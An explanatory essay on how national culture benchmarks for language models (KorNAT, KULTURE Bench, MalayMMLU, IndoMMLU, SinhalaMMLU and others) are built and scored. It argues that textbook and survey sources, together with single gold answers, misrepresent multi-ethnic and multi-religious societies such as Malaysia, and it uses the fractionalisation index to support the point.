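# National culture benchmarks for language models, and why they miss multi-ethnic and multi-religious societies

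## What a national culture benchmark tests, and what makes a society plural

In research on language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Every model gets the same questions, so researchers can compare one model with another, or a new version with an old one. A national culture benchmark tests a language model on the culture of one country. South Korea, Saudi Arabia, Indonesia and Malaysia all have at least one.

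A national culture benchmark measures culture indirectly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 conference articles, describes making a benchmark as turning an abstract concept into concrete tasks and metrics that stand in for it. A benchmark's "construct validity" is how well its scores serve as evidence about that concept. If a test of Malaysian culture has high validity, a model that does well on it more or less knows Malaysian culture. A high score on a test with low validity may be irrelevant or even misleading. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST inviting comment on draft guidance, calls automated benchmark evaluations a common measurement instrument but says that consistent practices for them "are only beginning to emerge".

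### From a question to a score

In the multiple-choice format, the model receives a question with, say, four lettered options and replies with a letter. A program compares that letter with the gold answer, which is the answer the benchmark counts as correct, and gives one point for a match and none otherwise. Accuracy is the number of matches divided by the number of questions, so a model that matches the gold answer on 700 of 1,000 questions scores 70 percent.

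Some of those points come from luck. With four options, blind guessing earns 25 percent on average, so a model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest can expect 62.5 percent (50 from knowledge, plus a quarter of the remaining 50). The bigger problem is that replies are scored only on whether they match the gold answer. A reply that is true of some of the country's people but differs from the gold answer gets the same score as nonsense.

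### Knowing a practice and sharing an opinion

"Culture" covers two things that benchmarks test in different ways. The first is cultural knowledge, which means knowing what people do, eat, celebrate or believe. In a typical item from *MyCulture*, a benchmark for Malaysia (Hew, Low and colleagues, 2025), the model must pick out the true statements from four about traditional food. The statements marked true are that nasi lemak usually comes with sambal and egg and that people often prepare rendang for festivals. Those marked false are that satay originated in Thailand and that traditional kuih (small cakes and snacks) are popular only in the state of Sabah.

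Value alignment is how closely a model's answers to opinion questions match those of a surveyed population. For example, the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about their beliefs, has respondents rate the statement "We depend too much on science and not enough on faith" from 1 (completely disagree) to 10 (completely agree). The question has no correct answer, so researchers can only compare the model's rating with the ratings that people in the country gave.

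AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, draw much the same line between culture as knowledge and culture as preference. They add two further ways of framing culture, as something people enact in context and as a source of stereotypes, but find that most of the prominent benchmarks lean on knowledge and preference. (They also complain that many benchmarks treat a country as if it were a culture.)

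The distinction between testing what a model knows about opinions and testing the opinions it expresses is less clear in practice. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, put World Values Survey questions to ten models, mostly with prompts that ask how someone from a given country would answer. A model can predict that person's opinion even if it doesn't lean towards that opinion when no country is mentioned, just as a pollster can predict the vote for a party they dislike. A good match with the survey under such a prompt may therefore reflect knowledge about opinions, and is weak evidence of the opinions the model expresses by default.

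The distinction between questions about practice and questions about opinion matters more where communities differ. A question about practice can have several correct answers at once. For example, one community marks the new year in January and another in April, and a well-informed model can report both. A question about opinion requires the model to match the full distribution of people's answers, and even a well-informed model cannot do that if it must reply with one number.

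### Four steps in making a benchmark

Benchmark makers choose their sources, write questions, set the gold answers and add up the scores. An invented question about what families serve at a wedding illustrates each step.

A school textbook may contain a sentence on wedding food, a survey may give percentages, and a local writer may remember a few weddings. These sources may disagree, and a writer who has only attended weddings in one community will not notice. The benchmark's makers then word the question. They can ask what people in this country serve at a wedding, without specifying a community, or they can ask what Tamil Hindu families serve. Next, someone has to choose one answer as correct, either because the textbook or an expert supports it or because most of the people asked gave it. Finally, the makers average the results over all the questions. If five questions in a thousand concern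 a small community, a model that gets all five wrong loses half a percentage point, and readers cannot tell why from the total.

### Plural societies

The term "plural society" goes back to J. S. Furnivall, a British colonial official turned scholar who wrote about Burma and the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. He described peoples who lived under one government while each kept its own religion, language and ways. "They mix, but do not combine," he wrote in 1948. In his account, they met as individuals to buy and sell in the marketplace, and even there the division of labour ran along racial lines.

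Critics soon thought this too simple. The anthropologist Maurice Freedman, writing about Malaya, objected that the ethnic divisions there were categories in people's minds rather than organised groups. None of them governed itself or formed a unit.

For testing language models, a plural society can be defined more loosely as a state in which several ethnic or religious communities live side by side and keep partly different practices. Neighbours also borrow each other's dishes and attend each other's festivals, and questions about practices that everyone shares cause no problem. Freedman's objection still applies to some extent, because a label such as "the Chinese" covers people who differ among themselves. A gold answer for "the Chinese of Malaysia" can be wrong for some of the people it covers, as one for "Malaysians" can, though on a smaller scale.

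People within one state may differ by region, ethnicity and religion, and one cannot stand in for the others. In Malaysia, Hew and colleagues name Malays, Chinese, Indians and indigenous groups among the communities, and Islam, Buddhism and Hinduism among the religions. They sort their questions by West Malaysia, on the mainland peninsula, and East Malaysia, on Borneo. But a Malaysian's religion doesn't determine their ethnicity or region. A Christian may be a Chinese shopkeeper in Penang, in the west, or an Iban farmer in Sarawak, in the east, and a Muslim may be Malay, of Indian descent, or a Bajau from Sabah. A benchmark could therefore include plenty of questions from both regions and still leave out Hindus altogether.

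### The fractionalisation index

Economists have a simple number for how divided a population is. The fractionalisation index is the probability that two people drawn at random from a country belong to different groups. If group *i* makes up a share $s_i$ of the population, then

$$F = 1 - \sum_i s_i^2$$

The reasoning is short. The chance that the first person comes from group *i* is $s_i$, and the chance that the second does too is again $s_i$, so both come from that group with probability $s_i^2$. Adding this up over all the groups gives the chance that the two people match, and subtracting from 1 gives the chance that they do not. For a country with groups of 60, 25 and 15 percent:

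$$F = 1 - (0.60^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.15^2) = 1 - (0.36 + 0.0625 + 0.0225) = 0.555$$

So a little over half of all random pairs would be mixed. The index is 0 when everybody belongs to one group. Two equal groups give 0.5, three give 0.667, and the value approaches 1 as groups become smaller and more numerous.

The standard values come from Alesina, Devleeschauwer and colleagues (2002), in *Fractionalization*, a working paper with separate indices for ethnicity, language and religion in about 190 countries. Alesina and colleagues published it in the *Journal of Economic Growth* in 2003, and researchers on language models now borrow the figures: Pothugunta and Lalor quote ethnic values of 0.011 for Japan, 0.491 for the United States and 0.588 for Malaysia. (The working paper has 0.0119 and 0.4901 for Japan and the United States, a difference too small to matter.) For eight countries the working paper's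 values, rounded to three decimals, are:

| Country | Ethnic | Language | Religious | Year of ethnic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.660 | 1990 |
| Japan | 0.012 | 0.018 | 0.541 | 1999 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.180 | 0.095 | 0.127 | 1995 |
| Singapore | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.656 | 2001 |
| India | 0.418 | 0.807 | 0.326 | 2000 |
| United States | 0.490 | 0.251 | 0.824 | 2000 |
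| Malaysia | 0.588 | 0.597 | 0.666 | 1996 |
| Indonesia | 0.735 | 0.768 | 0.234 | 1990 |

Two random South Koreans almost certainly share an ethnicity but will more often than not differ in religion. Two random Indonesians probably differ in ethnicity but probably share a religion. Of the eight countries, only Saudi Arabia is low on all three measures.

The index values also confirm that ethnicity and religion do not coincide in Malaysia. If each ethnic group had a single religion, every religious group would consist of one or more whole ethnic groups. Merging groups can only lower the index, so the religious value could not be higher than the ethnic one. In Malaysia it is higher, so at least one ethnic group in the data must contain more than one religion. The same is true of Singapore. In Indonesia and India the ethnic value is higher, so at least one religion there must span more than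 one ethnic group.

Calling a country "single-culture" on the basis of one index is therefore risky. Pothugunta and Lalor use only the ethnic index to classify Japan, Armenia, the Netherlands, Greece and Germany as single-culture, and the United States, Mexico, Malaysia, Colombia and Peru as multi-culture. This is a reasonable starting point for a study of ethnic diversity. But in the data of Alesina and colleagues, the Netherlands scores 0.722 on the religious index and Peru 0.199, so the two would switch categories if classified by religion.

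### What the index leaves out

The index depends heavily on what counts as a group. If a new census split the largest group in the 60-25-15 country into two groups of 30 percent each, the index would rise from 0.555 to 0.735 with no change in the population. Alesina and colleagues call ethnicity a "rather vague and amorphous concept". For Bolivia, their ethnic categories are largely racial and give 0.740, while languages give 0.224 because nearly 88 percent of the population speaks Spanish as a mother tongue. Somalia appeared fairly homogeneous before the civil war of 1991, with 85 percent of its people counted as Somalis, which keeps the index below 0.28. Clans became the main line of division during and after the war, and using them as the groups gives 0.812.

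According to the same paper, repressive governments, especially religious ones, can make it hard for people to be "counted" as members of a faith without official sanction. This can distort statistics on religion, and may affect the Saudi figure.

The data are also old. The ethnic figures for these eight countries date from between 1990 and 2001, and the language and religion figures come from the 2001 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Newer figures are available for religion. *Religious Diversity Around the World* (Tong 2026), a Pew Research Center report, uses 2020 estimates to score places from 0 (a single religious group) to 10 (a perfectly even split among seven categories, including one for people with no religion). Singapore scores 9.3, the highest of 201 countries and territories. South Korea scores 7.3, Malaysia 6.3 and the United States 5.8.

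These scores are not on the same scale as the older index, but the population shares Tong reports allow a rough comparison. South Korea is 48 percent unaffiliated, 32 percent Christian and 19 percent Buddhist, which gives a fractionalisation index of about 0.63, close to the 0.660 of two decades earlier. Singapore's shares (31 percent Buddhist, 20 unaffiliated, 19 Christian, 16 Muslim, 5 Hindu and 9 other) give about 0.79, well above the older 0.656. It is hard to say how much of that rise is real change and how much comes from using a different list of groups. The American case suggests that the list can matter a great deal. The United States has the highest religious fractionalisation of the eight countries in the older data, which distinguish 294 religions worldwide, but the lowest of the four scores above, which count all Christians as one group. Tong notes that counting denominations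 separately would raise the American score.

Even with perfect data, the index would count groups, not customs. People from different groups may eat the same breakfast, while members of the same group may disagree about whether religious authorities should interpret the law. A high value is a reason to suspect that one gold answer will misdescribe many people in a country. Checking this requires asking members of the different communities the same question and comparing their answers.

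## Questions taken from textbooks, exams and literature

Benchmark makers who need thousands of questions about a country usually take some from existing schoolbooks, exam papers, dictionaries and poems. Experts have checked many of these sources, and exam papers often come with answer keys. But an education ministry or examination board has largely decided what the questions can be about.

### KorNAT's common-knowledge questions

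South Korea's ethnic fractionalisation is close to zero, so a single national text should be able to represent the whole population there, if it can anywhere. *KorNAT* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of "national alignment" with South Korea. It has 4,000 questions about opinions, with answers from a survey, and 6,000 about common knowledge, meaning the basic knowledge that most people in the country recognise.

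For the common-knowledge questions, the makers collected 39 reference works, which were school textbooks and study materials for the Korean GED, an exam that gives people without a school diploma an equivalent qualification. The seven subjects also came from the GED curriculum and are Korean, social studies, Korean history, common sense, mathematics, science and English. Then 21 workers with college degrees rewrote material from the books as four-option questions. They did not use a language model because it might have introduced errors.

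Some questions need one fact, such as the era in which social classes first became distinct. Others need two, such as that era and the artefacts that come from it. The workers who wrote the two-fact questions had to meet stricter conditions, though either a score in the top 4 percent in the university entrance exam or a degree in the subject was enough. Different people then revised each question in two rounds. They compared it with the reference work, corrected typing errors and evened out the length of the options, because models tend to favour long ones.

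So the gold answer is what the book says, and nobody asks a sample of Koreans whether they know it or agree with it. The pass mark comes from the exam too. The GED requires 60 points, so Lee and colleagues treat a model with an accuracy above 0.6 as having sufficient common knowledge about the country. Three of the seven models they tested got there:

| Subject | HyperCLOVA X | PaLM-2 | Gemini Pro | GPT-4 | Average of all seven |
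|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 0.783 | 0.652 | 0.625 | 0.370 | 0.486 |
| Social studies | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.752 | 0.421 | 0.546 |
| Korean history | 0.761 | 0.531 | 0.491 | 0.335 | 0.429 |
| Common sense | 0.765 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.408 | 0.509 |
| Mathematics | 0.316 | 0.475 | 0.450 | 0.305 | 0.333 |
| Science | 0.666 | 0.673 | 0.648 | 0.387 | 0.468 |
| English | 0.869 | 0.834 | 0.798 | 0.473 | 0.601 |
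| Total | 0.707 | 0.664 | 0.639 | 0.386 | 0.482 |

The other three models (Claude-1, Llama-2 and GPT-3.5) scored between 0.320 and 0.335. All seven models are long out of date, so their scores are now useful mainly as evidence about the test.

HyperCLOVA X, which the Korean company Naver trained on a large amount of Korean text, had the highest overall score and led by a wide margin in Korean history. The total is the plain average of the seven subjects, so mathematics, science and English make up three sevenths of the score for "national" knowledge. PaLM-2 and Gemini Pro both passed the test overall despite scoring below 0.6 in Korean history, and both scored highest in English. HyperCLOVA X averaged 0.775 on Korean, social studies, history and common sense, but a mathematics score not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing lowered its total.

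GPT-4's results look implausibly low, since it answered fewer than half of a set of school-level English questions correctly. In the same year, it scored 80 percent on a large set of Malaysian school questions in *MalayMMLU* (Poh, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Random guessing scores higher on that test (38 percent), and the languages differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that something in the Korean set-up, perhaps the prompts, lowered GPT-4's score.

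### Idioms, poems and headlines

Literature can provide gold answers without a textbook author or an examiner. In a cloze test, the makers remove a word or a line from a text and ask the reader to restore it, so the correct answer is what the original author wrote. *KULTURE Bench* (Wang, Yeo and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,584 Korean questions in three sets, two of which use this format.

The idiom set has 1,631 questions. Korean has thousands of four-character idioms, many of them based on a story that a reader must know to understand them. For example, "an envoy sent to Hamhung" refers to someone who goes on an errand and never reports back, after an envoy of the early Joseon dynasty who did not return. The makers took 5,372 idioms from two dictionaries, searched newspaper articles from 2009 to 2022 for them, and blanked out each idiom they found. The model must pick the original idiom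 from five options.

Wrong options have to be tempting without also fitting the gap. Wang and colleagues used KorBERT, a Korean language model, to convert each idiom into a list of numbers. They then compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two idioms have similar meanings, and drew one wrong option from each of four bands between 0.5 and 0.9. They set the upper limit to exclude near-synonyms that would also be correct. They checked 50 items by hand, and only the original idiom fitted in each.

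The poetry set uses the same cloze format, with 453 single lines from 91 poems in Korean textbooks. In the third set, which has 1,500 items, the model reads a news article on a cultural subject and picks its headline from five options.

Clova X, Naver's chatbot, chose the right answer for 69.1 percent of the idioms, 37.8 percent of the poems and 92.8 percent of the headlines. GPT-4 scored 51.5, 45.7 and 89.7 percent. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Tiangong, a Chinese model, did much worse on idioms (31.6 and 26.9 percent) and on poems (25.6 and 14.6 percent), where guessing would score 20 percent. The headline scores measure little knowledge of Korean culture, since the models can read the article and even Tiangong scored 70.6 percent. Forty university students, half of them specialists in Korean studies, each answered 15 questions from each set, and both groups did better than the models, especially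 on poetry and news.

In a follow-up experiment, correct answers did not always rest on sound reasoning. Wang and colleagues asked three of the models to reason before choosing an idiom, then read 50 correct answers from each. The reasoning was sound in 96 percent of Clova X's answers, 74 percent of Tiangong's and only 46 percent of GPT-3.5's. The test of "Korean" culture also gave Tiangong credit for knowledge that Korea and China share, since 90 percent of the idioms it reasoned about correctly are still in use in China, where the form originated.

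Cloze questions also tie a benchmark to one written language. That is a small restriction in South Korea, but in Malaysia a set of Malay poems would leave out whatever Malaysians write in Tamil or Chinese. Translating the poems would remove much of the rhythm and wording that the correct choice depends on.

### A curriculum turned into questions by machine

Twenty-one people rephrased textbooks to build KorNAT. Two years later, Yoo, Cho and colleagues (2026) used language models for most of that work in *From National Curricula to Cultural Awareness*. Their pipeline, CuCu, turns a national curriculum into open-ended questions with written answers. Its output is mainly training data, though they suggest that practitioners could also use it to evaluate models.

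One benchmark is based on South Korea's 2022 social studies curriculum, divided into 357 learning outcomes. Each outcome pairs an objective with a standard for judging whether pupils have met it. Solar Pro 2 writes a question for each outcome, and GPT-4o rates from 1 to 5 how well the question covers it. Solar Pro 2 then revises the question until it scores 5, up to a maximum of five revisions. A filter then removes questions that are not specifically Korean. For example, it removes a question about the general causes of colonialism but keeps one about how Korean life changed under Japanese colonial rule. After filtering, 158 outcomes remain.

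Each of the 158 surviving questions gets two paraphrases, and each of the three wordings has three Korean versions, one that names no country, one that refers to "our" society and one that names South Korea. One of the paper's authors, who grew up and went to school in Korea, checks and corrects the Korean versions by hand. The pipeline then translates the version that names South Korea into English, Chinese and Japanese. With three wordings and six versions of each, the 158 questions become 2,844. Four open models answer every question at three levels, for young children, high school students and educated adults, and the answers go through further rounds of automatic checking and revision. This produces 34,128 question-answer pairs.

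Another model, GPT-5.2, judged 91 percent of the pairs to be in the right language and gave the pairs an average mark of 8.56 out of 10 for cultural appropriateness. When Yoo and colleagues trained a mid-sized model, Qwen3-14B, on a sample of the pairs, its accuracy on CLIcK, a test of Korean culture and language, rose from 0.587 to 0.662. But it also reached 0.636 when the same pipeline used learning outcomes that GPT-5.2 had made up without a curriculum. On CLIcK and two other tests of cultural knowledge, the made-up outcomes produced more than half of the improvement that the curriculum did.

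Two design choices would cause problems in a plural society. The version that names no country relies on the language to identify it, which is reasonable for Korean, if one ignores North Korea, but not for Malay. An automatic language identifier labelled more than half of the Malaysian questions in the set by Poh and colleagues as Indonesian. The "our society" version works only if everyone who uses the phrase means the same society. A Malaysian who asks what "we" serve at weddings may mean Malaysians, Tamils or the people of one town.

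The other choice is the filter, which keeps questions that reflect "social consensus institutionalized in Korean society". In practice this includes the state's position. One sample question asks why Dokdo, a group of islets that Japan also claims, belongs to South Korea. Some of the Japanese-language answers used the Japanese name for the islets, and some of the multilingual answers left out details of events such as the March First Movement, a major uprising against colonial rule. Yoo and colleagues write that the method suits South Korea because the borders of the state and the culture largely coincide there, but that it will be harder to apply to states with several cultural regions. They add that biases in a curriculum may pass into any model trained on it.

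### School exams in other countries

Most exam-based tests, such as China's CMMLU, follow the format of MMLU, an English benchmark with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. *MILU* (2024) covers 11 Indian languages and gives separate scores for subjects such as history and "arts and culture", so it can show whether a model scores lower in Telugu than in Hindi. Comparing a model's knowledge of two religious communities that share a language would require someone to label the questions by religion as well.

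Three tests from plural societies show how much depends on the school system behind the questions:

| | IndoMMLU (Indonesia) | MalayMMLU (Malaysia) | SinhalaMMLU (Sri Lanka) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 14,981 | 24,213 | 7,044 |
| Source | Exam questions that seven teachers gathered from the web | Practice questions that teachers wrote for an online platform | Mostly national and provincial exam papers |
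| Religions with their own subject | Islam, Christianity, Hinduism | Islam | Buddhism, Catholicism, Christianity, Islam |
| Separate score for culture | Yes, for nine local languages and cultures | No | Yes, for 1,608 hand-picked questions |

An overall score can hide how poorly a model does on questions about local language and culture. In *SinhalaMMLU* (Pramodya, Nelki and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 67.7 percent of all questions correctly, but only 39.4 percent of those that require knowledge of Sinhala language and culture. GPT-4o scored 63.0 percent overall and 39.1 percent on those questions.

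Indonesia's curriculum recognises differences within the country more than the other two do, because local governments decide which local language or culture their schools teach. Pupils in West Java study Sundanese, and those in West Sumatra study Minangkabau culture. Koto, Aisyah and colleagues (2023) could therefore draw a quarter of the questions in *Large Language Models Only Pass Primary School Exams in Indonesia* from such subjects. GPT-3.5 got 39.3 percent of these right, compared with 62.2 percent of the questions on the Indonesian language. Unfamiliar languages explain only part of the gap, because the Minangkabau exams are in Indonesian and the model still scored only 38.0 percent on the primary-school ones, compared with 74.7 percent on Indonesian language exams at the same level.

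Separate exams for each religion also avoid part of the problem of the single gold answer, because the correct answer in a Hindu religion paper only has to be right for Hindus, not for Muslims or Christians. In primary-school papers, GPT-3.5 scored 83.7 percent in Christianity, 78.6 in Islam and 66.7 in Hinduism. In senior high school papers it scored 62.0, 67.7 and 55.1, so with a pass mark of 65 it passed only in Islam. A single average for "religion" would have hidden these differences. Even so, a paper on Hinduism tests the version in the syllabus, which may differ from what people practise in a Balinese village.

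### What the curriculum leaves out

The Malaysian test is the clearest case of omission, because it has no subject on any religion other than Islam, although more than a third of Malaysians are not Muslims. Its "humanities" category has 4,395 questions, of which 4,169 are from Islamic studies, 130 are from a subject on the Quran and Sunnah (the example of the Prophet), and 96 are about sports science. GPT-4o's score of 88 percent in the humanities is therefore, in effect, a score in Islamic studies.

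Much of this imbalance comes from the school timetable. Muslim pupils in Malaysia take Islamic Education, while most others take Moral Education, which is not about any one religion and is not among the benchmark's 22 subjects. The imbalance may also reflect which teachers chose to upload questions. Other communities do appear in History and Local Studies, and Poh and colleagues give examples about traditional Chinese games and the harvest festival of the Kadazandusun, an indigenous people of Sabah. But these questions are not labelled or scored separately, so the results don't show whether a model can answer them.

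The Sri Lankan benchmark has no subject for Hinduism, although roughly one in eight Sri Lankans is Hindu. This is probably because Pramodya and colleagues collected exams in Sinhala, while most Sri Lankan Hindus are Tamils, many of whom attend school in Tamil. They accurately present the set as a test of Sinhala. It is not a test of Sri Lankan culture, though the list of subjects does not make that obvious. Indonesia's list is longer but still incomplete, with no subject for Buddhism or Confucianism, which the state also recognises.

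About half of South Koreans follow a religion, mainly Christianity or Buddhism, but none of KorNAT's seven subjects is about religion. Any questions about religion must come under history, social studies or common sense.

Omissions like these are hard to catch because the usual quality checks only compare questions with their sources. KorNAT's revisers compared each question with the book it came from, and CuCu's models compare each question with its learning outcome. These checks can find questions that misstate the source, but not subjects missing from it. If no textbook describes a Tamil Hindu wedding, no worker will write a question about one, and a model that lacks information about such weddings will lose no points, even if every question in the benchmark is flawless.

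Because better writing or more revision cannot fix this, the makers have to add another source, or at least compare the list of subjects with the country's actual communities before they name the test after the country.

### What citizens are expected to share

Defenders of textbook questions can reply that a curriculum records what a country's citizens are expected to have in common, rather than surveying their customs, and that a test of national knowledge might reasonably do the same. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea to the American educator E. D. Hirsch, who in 1983 used the term "cultural literacy" for the shared knowledge that lets members of a society communicate efficiently.

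Malaysia's government reasons in much the same way. In January 2026 the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, announced that all schools, including international, religious and Chinese-stream schools, must offer the national exams in Malay and History (Yunus, Rajaendram and colleagues, 2026, *Malay and History are a must across all Malaysian education systems*). One aim is to give pupils a common understanding of the nation's history. A chatbot that helps Malaysian teenagers revise should be tested on what these exams cover, and a question about the constitution has the same answer for a Malay, an Iban and a Tamil.

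The reply works well for civic facts, because the correct answers are the same for a Hindu and a Muslim in Delhi. Tanwar and colleagues built a test almost entirely from such facts, though they took them from Wikipedia lists rather than textbooks. Their 49,280 questions are about when wars began, when leaders were born, and where national parks and World Heritage sites are in nine countries, including India.

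It works less well for what most people mean by culture. A government's hope that citizens will share something is not evidence that they do, and extending a compulsory exam to more schools makes sense only if that common understanding is not yet secure. An experiment that Tanwar and colleagues cite in support of cultural literacy also gives some reason for doubt. In 1979 Steffensen and colleagues gave American and Indian readers of English two stories at the same reading level, one about an American wedding and one about an Indian wedding. Each group understood the wedding from its own country better. The study compared two countries, but family customs such as weddings also differ between communities within a country, and a national syllabus may do little to help pupils understand their neighbours' ceremonies.

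## Answers taken from opinion surveys

Opinion surveys are one way to find out what citizens share. In a benchmark based on such a survey, the gold answer is a distribution, meaning the percentage of people who chose each option. A model's reply earns more credit if more people gave the same reply, so an answer that 30 percent of the country gave scores higher than one that 5 percent gave, and neither is marked wrong.

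Keeping only the most popular answer would discard information. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) summarises a growing literature on this problem in datasets where several people judge the same text. Lee and colleagues had the same concern when they built the social-value half of KorNAT, which consists of 4,000 opinion questions.

### Questions drawn from the news

The makers started with 1,644 keywords. They took 125 from reports on social conflict by the polling firm Hankook Research and from an earlier Korean dataset on bias. The other 1,519, such as "national pension", "Bitcoin" and "general strike", appeared often in the articles of 54 Korean news organisations between August 2022 and July 2023.

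For each keyword, they collected about eight news articles. They gave GPT-3.5 one article at a time and told it to write ten short, neutral yes-or-no questions. Thirty-four college-educated workers revised the drafts, and seven of them checked the results. Unlike the textbook questions, these were not based on a reference book, and the makers hoped that a model would introduce less human bias.

One question is whether the authorities should publish the movements of people with mpox, and another is whether a court should shorten a drunk driver's sentence because he has cancer. The answers reflect opinions about one year's news more than lasting values, and Lee and colleagues accept that the set needs regular updates. At least one of their sample questions is about fact rather than values, namely whether the national pension fund lost money in 2022 because of reckless investment.

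Choosing topics by counting words in the national press would cause problems in a plural society, because it favours whatever concerns the largest readership. A dispute that matters a great deal to Malaysian Hindus might not appear in the country's newspapers often enough to be chosen.

### Who answered

The survey ran online in December 2023, with 6,174 participants over the age of 19. Participants answered an average of 152 of the 4,000 questions, which left about 219 usable answers per question, or roughly 22 from each of ten groups (men and women in five age bands). The options ran from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with "neutral" in the middle.

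About one in ten questions was a trap with an obvious answer. For example, participants had to choose "strongly disagree" unless they remembered exactly what they were doing at 13:11 on a particular day in 2015. Another one in ten reworded the same question about university entrance exams. Lee and colleagues discarded every answer from anyone who failed a trap question, strayed from their usual answer to the repeated question three or more times, or saw too few of these checks.

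They also measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when answers agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.654 for one person's answers to the repeated question, but only 0.127 for different people's answers to the same question. So most participants had stable opinions, and the spread in the survey comes mainly from real disagreement rather than carelessness.

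### Reweighting the answers

The sample did not look much like South Korea. Women made up 63 percent of it, and people aged 60 and over made up 11 percent, compared with 20 percent of the population. Lee and colleagues therefore gave each answer a weight:

$$w = \frac{P_{K,i}}{P_{S,i}} \times \frac{N_i}{N_{q,i}} \times w_{\text{edu}} \times w_{\text{res}} \times w_{\text{inc}}$$

The first factor is the share of age-and-gender group *i* in the Korean population divided by its share in the sample. Women in their thirties are 8.54 percent of the population but 15.40 percent of the sample, so their factor is 0.55. The second factor is the number of participants in the group divided by the number who answered question *q*. Together, these two factors make each group's total weight proportional to its share of the population, regardless of how many of its members answered. The last three factors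 correct for education, area of residence and annual income in the same way as the first. Dividing by the sum of the weights turns the results back into percentages.

Because older Koreans tend to have less schooling, multiplying the factors gives an older participant who left school early extra weight twice for partly the same reason. To avoid this, pollsters often use "raking", where they adjust the weights repeatedly until the totals for every trait match the population.

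The income weights are the bigger worry. Only 58 participants reported earning more than 100 million won a year, but the makers' figures put 17.8 percent of the population in that bracket, so each of these participants' answers counts 19.4 times. (The gap may be this wide because one set of figures is for households and the other for individuals.) A typical question has about two such participants, who together determine nearly 18 percent of the result. The income weights alone reduce the effective sample size from 219 answers to about 45, by the usual formula (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares). Lee and colleagues give a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, which ignores the weights. With 45 answers, the margin for an evenly split question is about 15 points.

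Errors of this kind largely cancel out over 4,000 questions. PaLM-2's average score was 0.330 before weighting and 0.331 after. But the published percentages for any single question are rough.

### Religion recorded, ethnicity not

The paper's appendix lists participants' religions, but the weights do not account for religion. Buddhists were 9.8 percent of the sample and 15.3 percent of the population, a gap that the other weights could have narrowed only by chance. The appendix also covers jobs, sexual orientation and disability, but not ethnicity.

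The omission can hardly change the national percentages in South Korea, because the ethnic minorities are so small. But it means nobody can look up, for example, how members of multicultural families answered, even though "foreigner" and "multicultural family" were among the keywords.

The bigger risk is that other researchers will copy the design. Lee and colleagues write that their framework can be adapted to any nation and encourage researchers elsewhere to do so. If a team in Malaysia used the same list of traits, its sample could match the census on age, gender, education, residence and income but still contain too few Indians or Ibans, and the team would have no way of noticing.

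### Three scores

KorNAT has three scores for social values. In the simplest, Social Value Alignment (SVA), a model picks one of the five options and earns the share of people who picked it too. If $r_{i,k_i}$ is the share for the option $k_i$ that the model chose on question *i*, then over *n* questions

$$\text{SVA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_{i,k_i}$$

Aggregated SVA (A-SVA) merges "strongly agree" with "agree" and "strongly disagree" with "disagree", which leaves three options. Neutral-processed SVA (N-SVA) keeps the five options but changes the gold answer on divided questions. If neither the two "agree" options combined nor the two "disagree" options combined have more than half of the answers, "neutral" gets full credit and the other options get none.

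| | SVA | A-SVA | N-SVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.450 | 0.626 | 0.625 |
| PaLM-2 | 0.331 | 0.532 | 0.302 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.303 | 0.513 | 0.312 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.290 | 0.435 | 0.315 |
| Claude-1 | 0.286 | 0.407 | 0.321 |
| GPT-4 | 0.260 | 0.448 | 0.300 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.414 |
| Llama-2 | 0.252 | 0.315 | 0.370 |
| Always "neutral" | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.388 |

Choosing among the five options at random would score an average of 0.200 on SVA, because the five shares add up to 1. Always answering "neutral" therefore scores slightly worse than guessing, and GPT-4 scores only a little better.

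The ranking depends heavily on the choice of score. HyperCLOVA X, the Korean model that led on textbook knowledge, comes second to last on SVA but first on N-SVA, where it is the only model to beat the always-neutral baseline. Lee and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to avoid topics that divide opinion. PaLM-2 leads on the first two scores and is second to last on the third. A model's measured alignment with Korea therefore depends partly on whether the score counts a neutral answer as a Korean opinion.

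The wording of the prompt also affects the score. GPT-4's SVA rose from 0.260 to 0.332 when Lee and colleagues asked how someone from Korea would respond, but it also rose to 0.309 when they asked about someone from the United States. Most of the gain must therefore have come from something other than knowledge of Koreans. Perhaps GPT-4 took sides more often, since it had declined to answer about 14 percent of the questions under the ordinary prompts.

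To check the scores against people's preferences, the makers showed 107 Koreans pairs of answers to 100 questions, one from PaLM-2 and one from Llama-2, each with reasons. More than half preferred PaLM-2's answer on 94 of the questions. This supports the ranking of the two models on A-SVA, though the check again relies on a majority vote.

Naver has made little use of KorNAT, although one of its researchers helped build it. The main Korea-centred comparison in the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) covers knowledge, language and instruction-following but does not include KorNAT. There seem to be few alternatives. Chae, Kim and colleagues, in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, describe a shortage of datasets for checking whether nationally developed models fit their users' social and cultural background.

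### Why the best possible score is 0.450

A model could score 1 on SVA only if every Korean gave the same answer to every question. Picking the most popular option each time gives the highest possible score, and that option has an average share of 45 percent. Merging the options raises the maximum score to 0.626, so part of the disagreement is only about strength of feeling, while the rest is about which side to take. Even with merged options, more than a third of the population, on average, chooses an answer other than the most popular one.

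The true ceiling is probably a little lower, because noisy percentages make the largest share look larger than it is, and the income weights add a good deal of noise. Before weighting, the ceiling was 0.421 and 0.613.

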